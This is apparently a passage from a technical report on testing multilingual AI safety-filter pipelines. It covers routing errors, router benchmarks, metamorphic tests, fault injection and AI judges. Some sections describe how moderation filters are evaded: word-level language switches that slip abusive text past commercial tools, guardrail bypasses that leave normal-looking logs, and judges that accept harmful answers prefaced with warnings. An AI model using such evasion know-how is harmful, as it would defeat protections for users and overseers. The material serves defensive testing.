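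The guard also fails to produce a usable decision for 1 to 5% of messages because its output isn't in the format the next program expects. A service with a million messages a day would need a fallback for 10,000 to 50,000 of them. If the fallback were the "no violation" route, any threats among those messages would go to a model instructed to be helpful.

### The best fixed model

The experiment with the single cautious route raises the more general question of whether a router does better than using one good option for everything. *False Floors* (Bhatti and Vaddina, 2026) shows that the answer can depend on how researchers pick that option.

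Bhatti and Vaddina used published results for 44 models on 393 harmful requests in seven categories from the benchmark HELM Safety. Two AI judges had rated each answer, and an answer counted as harmful if either judge rated it harmful. The router uses the words of a request to predict how likely each model in a pool is to give a harmful answer, then picks the model with the lowest prediction. They tested it on 200 random pools of each size (two, three and five models) and on the full pool of 44. They trained the router on some categories of harm and tested it on others.

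The alternative to a router is to send every request to the best fixed model, the one with the lowest average harm. A builder would have to choose this model using the training data, so an honest comparison uses that choice. If the model is instead chosen after seeing which one did best on the test data, the comparison is a hindsight comparison.

Suppose model A gives harmful answers to 15% of the training requests and model B to 20%, so a builder would choose A. On the unseen categories, A's rate is 28% and B's is 18%. A router that gives harmful answers to 22% of the requests in those categories is six percentage points better than A, the model the builder would have chosen, and four points worse than B, which the builder could not have known to choose.

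The actual results follow the same pattern. Harm here is the share of requests that got a harmful answer, averaged over pools and test rounds.

| Models in the pool | Hindsight choice | Honest choice | Router | Router minus hindsight | Router minus honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1873 | 0.2299 | 0.223 | +0.0355 | −0.0071 |
| 3 | 0.1278 | 0.1951 | 0.181 | +0.0536 | −0.0138 |
| 5 | 0.0654 | 0.1622 | 0.139 | +0.0732 | −0.0236 |
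| 44 | 0.0000 | 0.1127 | 0.082 | +0.0819 | −0.0308 |

With two models, the router gives 355 more harmful answers per 10,000 harmful requests than the hindsight choice (a difference of 0.0355) and 71 fewer than the honest choice (0.0071). With all 44 models, at least one model gave no harmful answers in each test round, so the hindsight choice scores zero and even a perfect router could only tie with it.

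Researchers use hindsight comparisons. For example, the benchmark LLMRouterBench picks its best single model in hindsight, although Bhatti and Vaddina found that this made no difference in the benchmark's own setting, which uses the full pool of 20 models.

### Where the gain or loss comes from

A router's harm can differ from a fixed model's only on the requests that it sends elsewhere. If ρ is the share of requests it moves, and L is the average increase in harm on those requests, then

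harm of router − harm of fixed model = ρ × L

Suppose the router moves 100 of 1,000 harmful requests. The fixed model would have given 30 harmful answers to those 100, and the models the router chose would give 23. L is (23 − 30) / 100, or −0.07, and the difference in harm is 0.10 × −0.07 = −0.007. The router prevents 7 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests, about the size of the gain in the two-model pools.

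The same formula applies to the 50 prompts that Kassem and colleagues tested. With GPT-4o as the fixed model, the matrix-factorisation router moved 96% of the prompts, and every move turned a refusal into a harmful answer. The excess harm was 0.96 × 1, or 0.96.

The formula holds within each test round, but multiplying averages across rounds can give the wrong answer. Suppose a router moves 10% of requests in one round and lowers their harm by 0.20, for a difference of −0.020. In the next round, it moves 50% and raises their harm by 0.02, for a difference of +0.010. The average difference is −0.005. Multiplying the average share, 30%, by the average change in harm, −0.09, gives −0.027, which overstates the router's benefit by a factor of about five.

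For the full pool of 44 models, the router agreed with the honest choice on every request in three of the five rounds. In each of the other two, it switched every request to a single different model, and harm fell by an average of 0.077 across those two rounds. Because the whole gain comes from these two rounds, the average reduction over all five is 2/5 × 0.077, or the 0.0308 in the table.

### Why the router stopped routing

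This happened because Bhatti and Vaddina let the router decide how much to rely on its reading of each request. For each model, it scores a request as

a × (predicted harm for this request) + (1 − a) × (the model's average predicted harm)

Suppose model A has a predicted harm of 0.20 for the threatening note and 0.30 on average, while model B has 0.24 and 0.22. If *a* is 1, the router picks A. If *a* is 0.5, the scores are 0.25 and 0.23, and it picks B. If *a* is 0, the scores depend only on the averages, so it picks B for every request.

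Tuning *a* on the training data gave a value of zero in 19 of 20 cases (five rounds at each of four pool sizes), which made the router another way to choose one fixed model. In the two-model pools, 98.2% of its average gain came from choosing a better fixed model, and in the larger pools all of it did. The median difference between the router and the honest choice was zero at every pool size. On unseen kinds of harm, this router therefore hardly ever used differences between requests to choose a safer model.

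The router did much better when the test requests came from the same categories as the training requests. In that case, it predicted fairly well which models would answer harmfully, and with two models it beat even the hindsight choice by 0.0241. A service whose harmful requests rarely change could benefit from such a router.

The size of the hindsight effect varies widely between datasets. In two-model pools, the gap between the honest and hindsight choices was about 0.045 on the HELM data with unseen categories and 0.003 with familiar ones. On AIR-Bench, another benchmark, the corresponding gaps were 0.0053 and 0.0002. Three of seven safety datasets passed the statistical test that Bhatti and Vaddina had set in advance. Copyright requests account for much of the HELM result, since removing them cut the difference between unseen and familiar categories from 0.041 to 0.011. The router's small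 advantage over the honest choice in two-model pools is steadier, at 0.006 under one judge and 0.009 under the other.

All of these datasets were in English, and the unseen categories were types of harm, not languages. A service that starts to receive messages in a new dialect faces a similar change, but this study doesn't show how well a router would handle it.

Using the safest model for everything would mean refusing more harmless requests, like the one from the student who couldn't sleep before an exam. The least harmful model in the pool of 44 refused harmless requests 1.62 times as often as the median model.

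## How can a whole pipeline be tested for routing errors?

An end-to-end test runs raw messages through every stage of the pipeline and scores the final decision. It can measure how many threats in Swiss German get through, for example, which separate tests of the language detector and the safety filter may not reveal. To find out which stage caused the errors, the builder also has to run the same messages with some stages corrected.

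### Why common tests miss these errors

Many tests feed each text straight to the filter, as Sabadin and colleagues did in eleven languages. The detector and router never run, so their mistakes can't affect the score. A test that runs the router but supplies the true language label still misses the detector's mistakes. Even when every stage runs, an average over all languages can hide errors in a rare one.

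*Safety-Aware Cascaded Inference for Crop Damage Assessment with Controlled Error Trade-offs* (2026) gives an idea of how much a test can miss when it ignores routing. It describes a pipeline in which one model picks out pictures of damaged crops and a second classifies the damage. When the second model received every picture of damaged crops, regardless of the first model's decisions, its F1 was 0.932. Perfect routing produced the same score because routing couldn't affect it in this test. When the second model received only the pictures that the first one sent it, the pipeline's F1 was 0.767. The two scores cover different sets of pictures, but the researchers attribute the gap to healthy crops that the first model wrongly passed on.

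Ren, Zhao and Sun (2026) tested a moderation pipeline of three English classifiers in *Cascading versus Joint Modeling for Hierarchical Offensive Language Detection*. The first classifier predicts whether a tweet is offensive, the second whether an offensive tweet has a target, and the third what kind of target it is. If the first labels an offensive tweet as harmless, the other two never run. The pipeline got every decision right for 71.7% of 1,321 tweets, and the researchers traced 19.6% of the errors to the first classifier.

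The 19.6% share looks too low. The first classifier's F1 was about 0.77, which implies that it misjudged at least a sixth of the tweets, or more than half of the chain's errors. The 19.6% may include only some of its mistakes, or be a share of all tweets. Publishing the raw counts for each stage would settle the question.

### Recording every decision

A tester needs a record of what each stage did with each message. Suppose the service's rules send Swiss German to the German filter, but the detector labels the threat to the neighbour Dutch. The records of two runs might look like this:

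| Field | As deployed | True route forced |
|---|---|---|
| Detected language and score | Dutch, 0.71 | Dutch, 0.71 |
| Language given to the router | Dutch | Swiss German |
| Route | Dutch filter | German filter |
| Filter version | 3.2 | 5.0 |
| Harm score and threshold | 0.12, threshold 0.30 | 0.78, threshold 0.30 |
| Fallback used | No | No |
| Verdict | Allow | Block |

Without these fields, the tester would know only that the threat got through. The version matters because a filter update and a detector update in the same week could produce the same symptom.

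*CARE* (2026) describes a system for improving customer-service agents. For each confirmed failure, the system stores the agent's full sequence of steps, the instructions and tools in use, any recent changes to them, and the version of the AI judge involved. Where possible, it then replays the failure, changing one part at a time. If that doesn't isolate a cause, the failure keeps an "unknown" or multiple-cause label.

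### Writing matched messages

The test messages should come in matched sets that express the same meaning in each form people use, whether standard, mixed, dialectal or romanised. For the student, one set could include "Mañana tengo el examen y no puedo dormir, ¿algún consejo?" and the mixed version with "exam" and "I can't sleep". Both harmful and harmless messages need such sets, because a filter that blocks all Swiss German would get a perfect score on harmful messages alone.

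Testers should keep the results for each form of text separate. After further training, one model built on English text correctly sorted 96.2% of the mixed and romanised messages in *PolyRoute*, but only 73.6% of messages in twelve languages written in their usual scripts. A builder who tested only mixed text would have badly overestimated how well the model handles those languages.

Speakers of each language should write the test messages, because translation causes problems. In *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), government bodies from Singapore, Japan, Kenya, Canada and elsewhere translated more than 6,000 prompts to test two language models in ten languages. Machine translation into Cantonese kept drifting into Mandarin and needed heavy editing. English names left in other prompts accidentally turned them into mixed-language text. One prompt about the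 copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land" was meant to be harmful, but it was harmless in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked, because the copyright had already expired there.

Translations are also hard to check without someone who speaks the language. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study, people read all 580 German, French, Turkish and reworded English requests. Nobody on the team could read Swahili or Amharic, so for those languages the team relied on two AI judges and on translating the text back into English. Back-translation can reveal a change of meaning, but it can't show whether an Amharic speaker would write that way.

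### Running each message three ways

The builder runs every message through the pipeline as deployed, again with the correct route forced, and then through every filter. In the earlier hypothetical service, the deployed pipeline missed 270 of 1,000 harmful messages. If it misses only 100 with the correct routes forced, the other 170 misses come from routing.

Because both runs use the same messages, the tester can also compare them one by one:

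| | Caught with true route | Missed with true route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught as deployed | 710 | 20 | 730 |
| Missed as deployed | 190 | 80 | 270 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

In this example, wrong routes caused 190 misses but also let the pipeline catch 20 harmful messages that the right filter would have missed, so the net increase is 170 misses. Better routing can't help with the 80 messages missed both times, which need a better filter. The same comparison on harmless messages shows how many false alarms come from routing.

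Running each message through every filter can reveal poor routing rules. If a multilingual filter catches more Swiss German threats than the German filter does, the builder should change the rules, even though every message was routed as they specify. This run also shows how much harm a routing mistake would do, even if the detector hasn't made it yet. With 2,400 messages and six filters, it takes 14,400 checks, which require little compute if the filters are small.

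Sometimes no available filter works well enough in a language for correct routing to help. *Translate, then Detect* compared toxicity classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text above a random harmless one, where guessing gives 0.5. On text unlike the classifiers' training data, the best one scored 0.88 in Spanish, but 0.46 in Hindi and 0.38 in Malayalam, both worse than guessing.

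The closest published example of a forced-route comparison is in *PolyRoute*, which uses customer-support messages. Its router should send English to one model and every other language to a second one. Of 322 non-English messages, it sent nine to the English model, all labelled Turkish. Those nine were almost a third of the Turkish messages, but both models sorted them correctly, so the misrouting changed no decisions. A simple check suggests that two of the messages labelled Turkish are in English, so one or two of the nine may have been routed correctly. Nine easy support requests are weak evidence about threats, but they show why a tester should count changed decisions as well as wrong labels.

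### What the attribution assumes

Forcing a route is one case of a more general method. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) applied it to a system that captions pictures. The first part of the system lists the objects and activities in a picture, the next writes possible captions, and the last chooses one. For 1,000 pictures, the team paid people to correct the output of one part, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and had people rate the resulting captions.

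| Part corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| List of objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Possible captions | 59.3% |
| Choice of caption | 73.6% |
| All three | 86.9% |

The system's designers wrongly expected the first part to matter more than the last. Some corrections even made the captions worse. In one case, people removed a computer from the list because it wasn't in the picture. The next part of the system then treated a teddy bear wearing glasses as so unlikely that it produced a caption about a person instead. Correcting only the activities slightly lowered the share of satisfactory captions, to 57.1%.

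The same thing could happen in a safety pipeline. If the Dutch filter's developers had trained it on the messages it received, it might have learned to recognise Swiss German threats. Sending Swiss German messages to the German filter instead could then increase the number of missed threats.

Nushi and colleagues' method requires a system with separate parts whose outputs people can read and correct. A language label is easy to read and correct, but the tester has to know the true language. If a sentence is valid in both Bosnian and Croatian, the tester should accept either route.

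Forcing the label must also change only the route. If the label tells a translator which language to translate from, or sets the filter's threshold, the count of 170 misses includes those effects too. The builder may want that count, but a better router alone might not prevent all 170 misses.

These tests also assume that a filter gives the same verdict each time. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, changed 12.7% of its verdicts when they altered only the spaces in a request, while Gemini 3.8 Flash changed none. Before attributing a difference in results to the route, a tester can run the pipeline twice on the same requests in its deployed configuration and see how much the results vary.

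Finally, correcting the routes prevents 170 misses only with the current filters. If the builder first improves the wrong filter, as in the earlier example, total misses fall from 270 to 170, and correcting the routes then prevents only another 70. If the builder corrects the routes first, improving the wrong filter prevents no further misses, because the misrouted messages no longer reach it. Neither order is more correct, so it would be misleading to treat 170 as a fixed count of the misses caused by routing.

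### Changing the form but not the meaning

Metamorphic testing can find errors without a correct answer for every message. The tester rewrites a message in a way that shouldn't affect the decision and checks whether the decision holds. If *f* is the pipeline, *x* the original message and *g* the rewriting, the test is whether

f(g(x)) = f(x)

A routing test should apply this rule to the verdict but not always to the route. When someone rewrites a standard German threat in Swiss German, the detected variety should change and the filter may change too, but the service should still block the message.

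In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) used this method to test moderation tools from Google, Baidu and Huawei. They based eleven kinds of rewriting on a study of 2,000 real messages. Most imitate deliberate evasion, but one replaces a word with its translation, which bilingual people also do in ordinary writing. The team put Spanish words into English texts and English words into Chinese ones. The table shows the results for abusive texts.

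| Tool | Original texts caught | Share of those missed after the language switch |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,306 of 1,633 | 57.7% |
| Baidu | 985 of 1,515 | 38.0% |
| Huawei | 598 of 1,515 | 76.3% |

Ordinary code-switching would probably cause fewer misses, because the team replaced words that are especially typical of abusive text. The tools are also several years old. A more general weakness of the method is that a filter passes a metamorphic test if it misses both versions of a threat. Huawei's tool missed 917 of the original texts (middle column), and the last column leaves them out. The builder therefore still needs messages with known labels.

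Failed tests become less informative once a developer adds them to the training data. Wang and colleagues retrained an abuse classifier on 300 such failures, and its error rate on language switches fell from 76.2% to 5.9%. They generated the new tests by the same rules as the training examples, so the classifier may do worse on mixed-language text that people write.

The rewriting can go wrong. Wang and colleagues had two annotators rate 100 examples of each kind from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.51 for whether the text was still toxic and 4.12 for whether a real user might write it. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) reports about 560,000 metamorphic tests of language models, with an average failure rate of 18%. It warns that a paraphrase can change the meaning and that two different answers can both be acceptable. *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language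 Processing* (2025), the full study behind those tests, calls false alarms a major remaining challenge.

Some filters also change their verdicts when a text is reworded in the same language. According to *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), paraphrases changed the verdict of the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 in 50% of the cases it had confidently rated unsafe and 0.25% of those it had confidently rated safe. A tester who compares only English and Swiss German could mistake this sensitivity for a language problem.

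Demirkiran and Ernstberger's study also tested English rewordings and spacing changes, which help separate the effect of translation from noise. Translation into Turkish changed 9.3% of the verdicts of one guard, TS-Guard. English rewordings changed up to 6.4% and spacing alone changed 4.5%, so nearly half of the 9.3% was probably noise.

Metamorphic checks can also apply to each stage. In *SETA*, Chowdhury and D'Souza (2026) logged every model in a system that inspects railways from images. They checked each model's output and whether the same later models ran on both versions of an image. For a multilingual pipeline, a better check would be whether each version took the route the rules prescribe, since the correct filter may differ by language.

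Chowdhury and D'Souza score each stage by the share of failed tests in which it broke its own rule. If 200 pairs of messages fail and the detector returned a wrong language in 120 of them, the detector scores 0.60. They warn against simply blaming the first stage that fails, because incomplete checks may have missed an earlier mistake. The score measures how often a stage's faults accompany a failure. Replacing a stage's output with the correct one tests more directly whether those faults cause the failure.

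A builder can also draw tests from the vendor's documentation. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the safety claims a model's developer has published to decide what to test. A builder could do the same with a list of supported languages, by sending harmful and harmless messages in each one and checking that the promised filter runs.

### Breaking a stage on purpose

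Ordinary test messages may never make the detector crash. Fault injection means causing such a failure deliberately, preferably on a copy of the service that no real users depend on. The builder puts a small program between two stages and has it delay, remove or replace what passes through. For the language detector, the faults could include these:

| Injected fault | What the tester checks |
|---|---|
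| The detector doesn't answer within the time limit | Whether the service blocks the message, allows it or uses a fallback, as its settings specify |
| The detector returns "unknown" | Which filter runs, and how many harmful messages it misses |
| The detector returns a language with no rule | Whether the message skips filtering |
| The detector returns a plausible wrong language | How often the final verdict changes |
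| The label arrives in the wrong format | Whether the router rejects it or silently picks a default |

If the service allows the threat to the neighbour after a timeout, it fails open. The tester should inject the same faults when sending the exam question, because a service that blocks everything during an outage would pass a test made only of threats. The tester should take wrong labels from the detector's real mistakes, because random labels would often be languages that the detector never confuses with Swiss German.

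Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Agentic Executions Fail*, injected ten kinds of fault into five applications in which several AI agents work together. The faults included 15-second delays, tasks sent to the wrong agent, and a guardrail that passed a request it should have blocked. They used five inputs for each fault in each application, for a total of 250 faulty runs. They also ran each input without a fault and compared the two logs to verify that the fault had occurred. Without that check, a tester might conclude that a service had withstood a fault that never happened.

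They then asked language models to identify the fault from a log. DeepSeek-v4-pro picked the correct fault from ten kinds in 24.8% of cases. The bypassed guardrail was almost impossible to identify, even when the log was compared with one from a normal run. A bypassed guardrail leaves the same "pass" record as a correctly cleared message, so monitoring software that looks for errors and delays is likely to miss it. Sending a few messages that the service must block would reveal the failure, because the tester already knows the right verdict.

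The log should mark each injected fault so that nobody later mistakes it for a real one. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes a tool that does this by adding a note to the normal log entry for the affected step.

### How many messages are enough?

A test without any errors doesn't prove that the error rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of no errors in *n* independent trials is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the test still allows at 95% confidence:

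p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3/n

| Trials without an error | Highest rate still allowed |
|---|---|
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A pipeline that wrongly blocks none of 300 harmless test messages could still have a false-alarm rate of 1%, which would mean blocking 10,000 of every million harmless messages. *PolyRoute* has only about 27 messages per language, so a system with a perfect score in one language could still have an error rate above 10% in that language. Even the full set of 322 messages is too small to reliably distinguish good systems that differ by less than about four percentage points.

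Each combination of language and form needs its own sample. Ten languages in four forms, with 300 harmful and 300 harmless messages per combination, require 24,000 messages. A builder who can't manage that many could start with the languages and forms that users write most, plus those where a miss would do the most harm.

The trials also have to be independent. Demirkiran and Ernstberger tested 1,220 agent steps from only 58 user requests, and acknowledge that their margins of error are probably too narrow. Likewise, a builder learns much less from 300 variations on ten threats than from 300 different threats.

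Comparing two runs of the same messages is more efficient than comparing separate samples. In the hypothetical service, the verdicts differed for 190 messages in one direction and 20 in the other. The standard error of the difference is

√(190 + 20 − 170²/1,000) ≈ 13.5

The 95% range is therefore about 170 ± 26 misses per 1,000 harmful messages, or 144 to 196. That is precise enough to show that routing is a serious problem, but a test with only 100 messages would have a much wider range.

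### Auditing live traffic

Matched sets can't show how often people write in each form or what new slang they use. To find out, the builder needs speakers to read a random sample of real messages, with suitable privacy protections. The sample should not be chosen by detected language alone. If reviewers who know Swiss German read only messages labelled Swiss German, they will miss a Swiss German threat that was labelled Dutch.

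Harmful messages are rare, so auditors must read many allowed messages to find the few that were missed. Suppose a service allows 990,000 messages and blocks 10,000. Reviewers read 3,000 of the allowed messages and find three harmful ones, which suggests that about 990 got through. They also read 500 blocked messages and find that 400 were harmful, which suggests 8,000 correct blocks. The estimated miss rate is 990 / 8,990, or 11%. But because reviewers found only three missed messages, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.5% to 27%.

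The estimate becomes more precise if the tester reads more messages from groups where mistakes are likely, such as messages with low detector scores, fallbacks and cases where two detectors disagree. The tester then has to weight the results by how common each group is. The sample must still include some random messages, because a detector can give a wrong label with high confidence, as langid.py did when it labelled an African-American English tweet Danish.

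### Can an AI judge replace human annotators?

If speakers wrote the test messages to be clearly harmful or harmless, each message has a known label, and a program can compare the filter's decisions with those labels. Live messages and chatbot answers have no labels, and people are slow to read thousands of them, so many testers use another language model as a judge.

In the joint exercise, Vij and colleagues tested how reliable a model judge was by having people label the same answers from both chatbots. The judge and the people disagreed on more than 5% of answers in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu at 15.0% and Mandarin Chinese at 10.6%. For Farsi, French and Korean, it was between 6.7% and 8.9%.

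The most common reason was an answer that began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. In one case, someone asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model mentioned legal issues but explained what the test would require, and the judge accepted this because of the warning. The Cantonese annotators noticed that the judge also accepted answers that encouraged harmful ideas, as long as they didn't give detailed steps.

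In Japanese, the disagreement is larger than the 17-point effect of routing in the hypothetical service. If the judge made the same mistakes in both runs, many would cancel out. But a wrong route can change which model answers, and one model may give more warnings than another, so the judge's mistakes could make a dangerous route look safe.

The judge's instructions can also affect its verdict. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) describes an agent that tried to copy prices from a competitor's website without checking its terms of service. A Claude Haiku judge called this unsafe when the policy said "must not" and safe when it said "is prohibited from". Some changes of verdict are appropriate. Another judge correctly called a borderline marketing email unsafe under a strict policy and safe under a lenient one. A tester should keep the judge's version and the wording of its instructions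 fixed across all runs.

People need to check a random sample of the judge's verdicts in every language, including those on answers it accepted. People also make mistakes, and annotators in the joint exercise sometimes changed their minds when they reread an answer. Most languages had only a few annotators. Vij and colleagues also based their results on a single run per language, after repeated runs in English and Japanese had given similar results. They recommend clearer rules for borderline cases, several runs, and a second annotator to check the first.

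The exercise tested models directly, without a router. In every language except English and French, the models sometimes mixed languages in their answers. For example, a model answered one question written entirely in Telugu partly in English. If a service filters answers as well as questions, the tester should log the language of each answer separately and include mixed-language answers in the test.

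### Which steps have been tried?

Researchers have tried most of these steps somewhere, but no published study appears to have put them all together on a multilingual safety pipeline.

| Step | Closest published example | Tried on a safety pipeline? |
|---|---|---|
| End-to-end run in many languages | X-Guard, with 132 languages | Yes, but on clean translated text and without separate error rates for the detector |
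| True route forced | *PolyRoute*, on customer support | No |
| Every filter on the same texts | Sabadin and colleagues, in eleven languages | Only on the filters, without a router |
| Correcting one part and rerunning | Nushi and colleagues, on picture captions | No |
| Metamorphic tests | Wang and colleagues, on moderation tools | Yes, but without tracing the route |
| Fault injection | Zhang and colleagues, on groups of agents | Partly, because it included guardrails but no language detector |
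| People checking an AI judge | Vij and colleagues, in ten languages | Only on the answers of two models |

The full set of dialectal and romanised messages, the faults in the language detector and the weighted audit are therefore proposals. The forced-route run is probably the easiest to add, because a team that already has messages in known languages can reuse them and change only the label the router receives.

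## Which designs limit the harm from a wrong route?

Language detectors will keep mislabelling some messages, especially short, mixed-language and dialectal ones, but the rest of the pipeline affects how much harm that does. A builder can drop the detector and use a single filter for all languages, run several filters on each message, or let the detector return several languages or none. Each option reduces the harm from wrong labels but adds false alarms, delay or new kinds of error.

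### One filter for every language

With a single multilingual filter, no message can go to the wrong filter. *PolyGuard* (Kumar, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes one for 17 languages, trained on 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million were machine translations of an English dataset, and the rest came from real conversations with chatbots. On the team's own test set, the best version had an F1 of 87.1, compared with 68.0 for Llama Guard 3.

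The team also tested requests that mix languages. PolyGuard's F1 fell from 94.1 on the English versions to 88.6 on the mixed ones. The F1 of MD-Judge, another open filter, fell from 91.2 to 50.0. The two filters scored almost equally well in English, so an English test wouldn't have shown which one could safely replace a router.

Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects, according to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). But Chinese and English make up almost half of its safety training data, and all languages outside the top 13 together make up 5.6%. In most languages, the filter therefore depends heavily on what the underlying Qwen3 model learned before safety training.

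Qwen3Guard can call a text safe, unsafe or controversial. To create the middle label, its developers trained some models that tended to flag borderline texts and others that tended to pass them, and marked a text as controversial where they disagreed. A builder chooses between a strict setting, which treats controversial texts as unsafe, and a loose one, which treats them as safe. The choice matters far more in some languages than in others. These are F1 scores for the 8-billion-parameter version on RTP-LX, a benchmark of toxic prompts:

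| Language | Strict | Loose |
|---|---|---|
| English | 92.1 | 74.8 |
| Spanish | 88.9 | 77.4 |
| Japanese | 91.3 | 53.9 |
| Arabic | 88.4 | 43.5 |
| Average of 30 other languages | 83.9 | 43.9 |

*SingGuard* (2026), which describes a filter from the Chinese company Ant Group, compares the same two settings on two multilingual benchmarks. The loose setting's F1 fell from 0.84 on PolyGuardPrompts, the test set from Kumar and colleagues, to 0.52 on RTP-LX, while the strict setting's F1 fell only from 0.88 to 0.86. The loose setting rarely flagged harmless prompts on either benchmark, but it missed 25% of harmful prompts on PolyGuardPrompts and 65% on RTP-LX.

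Language explains only part of that fall. The loose setting scores 85.6 on the English test set from which PolyGuardPrompts was translated, about 11 points more than on the English part of RTP-LX. The drop across all languages is 32 points, so roughly a third of it may come from the difference in the kind of text.

Nvidia's filter performs more evenly across languages. In *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator*, Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report F1 scores for 12 languages, from 0.781 in Thai to 0.846 in English. On another benchmark, the filter did slightly better in Vietnamese and Russian, which weren't among its training languages, than in English. But the team warns that it may miss harm in less represented dialects, and the results give one score each for German and Hindi, with none for Swiss German or romanised Hindi.

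Removing the router therefore prevents wrong routes but doesn't make protection equal across languages. It also makes some differences harder to correct. Without a language label, for example, a builder can't use Qwen3Guard's strict setting for Arabic and the loose one for English. The builder could use the strict setting for every language, but on one English benchmark with permissive rules, that setting lowers the large version's F1 from 81.3 to 68.8.

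### Translating every message

Translating text into English lets a builder use one filter that works well in English. This can help most in languages where direct classifiers fail. In *Translate, then Detect*, the best direct classifiers for Hebrew and Kannada had AUCs of 0.44 and 0.42, worse than guessing.

Translating every message also avoids a weakness of pipelines like X-Guard, where a message mislabelled as English skips the translator. But some translators require the source language as an input, so a builder who uses one still needs a detector.

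The risk that a translation adds or hides toxic content also remains. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) concentrates on added toxicity because users of translations find it more troubling. For a safety filter, hidden toxicity is at least as serious, because the filter will pass a threat that has been mistranslated as a polite request.

Tan and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to translate Singaporean comments into Malay and Tamil as training data for their filter. The translations made the filter worse, so the team removed them. After reading some of the translations, they suspected that the model had either softened the toxic comments or misunderstood the context.

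*Omnilingual MT* also describes OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages that works without translation. When the researchers trained it only on English and Spanish, it had an average AUC of 0.82 across 30 test languages. This result is promising, but it doesn't show how well the classifier works in languages outside those 30.

### Several filters at once

A builder can also run several filters on every message and act on the strictest verdict. If filter *i* has a false-alarm rate f<sub>i</sub> and the filters make their mistakes independently, the combined rate is

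F = 1 − Π<sub>i</sub> (1 − f<sub>i</sub>)

If five filters each flag 1% of harmless messages and their mistakes are independent, together they will flag 1 − 0.99<sup>5</sup>, or about 4.9%. If their mistakes are related, the combined rate can range from 1%, when they all flag the same messages, to 5%, when no two filters flag the same message.

To bring the total back to 1%, each filter would have to flag only about 0.2%. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) describes the same correction for combining statistical alarms. Raising each filter's threshold that far would also make it miss more harmful messages. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) reports a similar trade-off in training. When its developers relabelled about 19,000 borderline answers as safe, the filter's false-alarm rate halved, but it also caught 17 percentage points less of the harmful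 content.

A rate of 1% is optimistic for current filters. *Exstill* (2026), a report on a computer chip, includes a test in which a team compared two of its own filters with four public ones. Llama Guard 4 flagged 6.8% of a set of harmless texts, the larger of the team's own filters flagged 9.8%, and three others flagged between 17.8% and 29.2%. Running the two filters with the lowest rates together would flag between 9.8% and 16.6%. Some of these flags may not be false alarms, because benchmarks contain mistakes. When the HaloGuard team reviewed 3,107 errors by one version of its filter, it attributed 19.4% to wrong benchmark labels and 18.1% to differences in policy.

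Running both filters on every message reduces misses but increases false alarms. In the hypothetical service from earlier, the right filter misses 10% of harmful messages and flags 2% of harmless ones, while the wrong filter misses 60% and flags 12%. With routing, the service misses 27% and flags 4.4%. With both filters, it would miss at most 10% but flag between 12% and 14%. For 999,000 harmless messages, that means at least about 120,000 false alarms, compared with about 44,000 with routing.

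Adding more filters helps only if they fail on different messages. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) points out that models from different companies can share training data and design choices, and so make the same mistakes. If only one of five filters works on Swiss German, the other four add false alarms and catch little. Requiring two filters to agree would cut the combined false-alarm rate from 4.9% to about 0.1%, but the threat to the neighbour could then get through because only one filter can read it.

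### Several languages, or no answer

A compromise that takes less compute is to run only the filters for languages the message might contain. If the detector returns both English and Spanish for the student's message about the exam, the router can use both filters. Methods such as MaskLID can detect more than one language in a message, and a wrongly detected language adds only one unnecessary check.

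A detector can also abstain. *GlotLID* (2023) gives a simple rule in which the detector returns the most probable language only if its probability reaches a threshold θ:

if max<sub>ℓ</sub> P(ℓ | text) < θ, return "undetermined"

The right threshold depends on the detector. The GlotLID paper used a threshold of 0.7 for CLD3 but not for the fastText detectors, because that threshold would have severely reduced the number of languages they identified.

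*Building a Better Language Detection Model for Fin* (Patel, 2025) describes how Fin, Intercom's customer-service chatbot, handled abstention. When its fastText detector wasn't confident enough, Fin used the language of the user's browser or a default chosen by the business. The confidence threshold rejected some correct guesses, such as French for "combien coute le pass eleve" at 47% confidence, and accepted some wrong ones, such as German for "im julia" at 99%.

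Patel lists three correct guesses with low confidence and six wrong ones with higher confidence. Any threshold low enough to accept one of the correct guesses would also accept at least five of the wrong ones. But Patel chose these examples to illustrate the problem, and in a sample of real conversations, more than 99% of the confident labels were right. Replacing fastText with a transformer raised the share of conversations in which Fin could identify the language by 6 percentage points, so a better detector can reduce the need to abstain.

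A wrong default makes Fin answer in the wrong language. In a safety pipeline, defaulting to English would send many Swiss German threats to the English filter. A more cautious default is to run several filters on messages whose language is uncertain and act on the strictest result.

The table below applies this to 1,000 harmful and 1,000,000 harmless messages, with the same two filters as before. The detector classifies 75% of messages correctly when it never abstains. The default runs both filters, and the table assumes that together they miss 10% of harmful messages and flag 14% of harmless ones.

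| Threshold | Right label accepted | Wrong label accepted | Sent to default | Harmful missed | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 25% | 0% | 225 | 4.5% |
| 0.5 | 70% | 15% | 15% | 175 | 5.3% |
| 0.7 | 60% | 8% | 32% | 140 | 6.6% |
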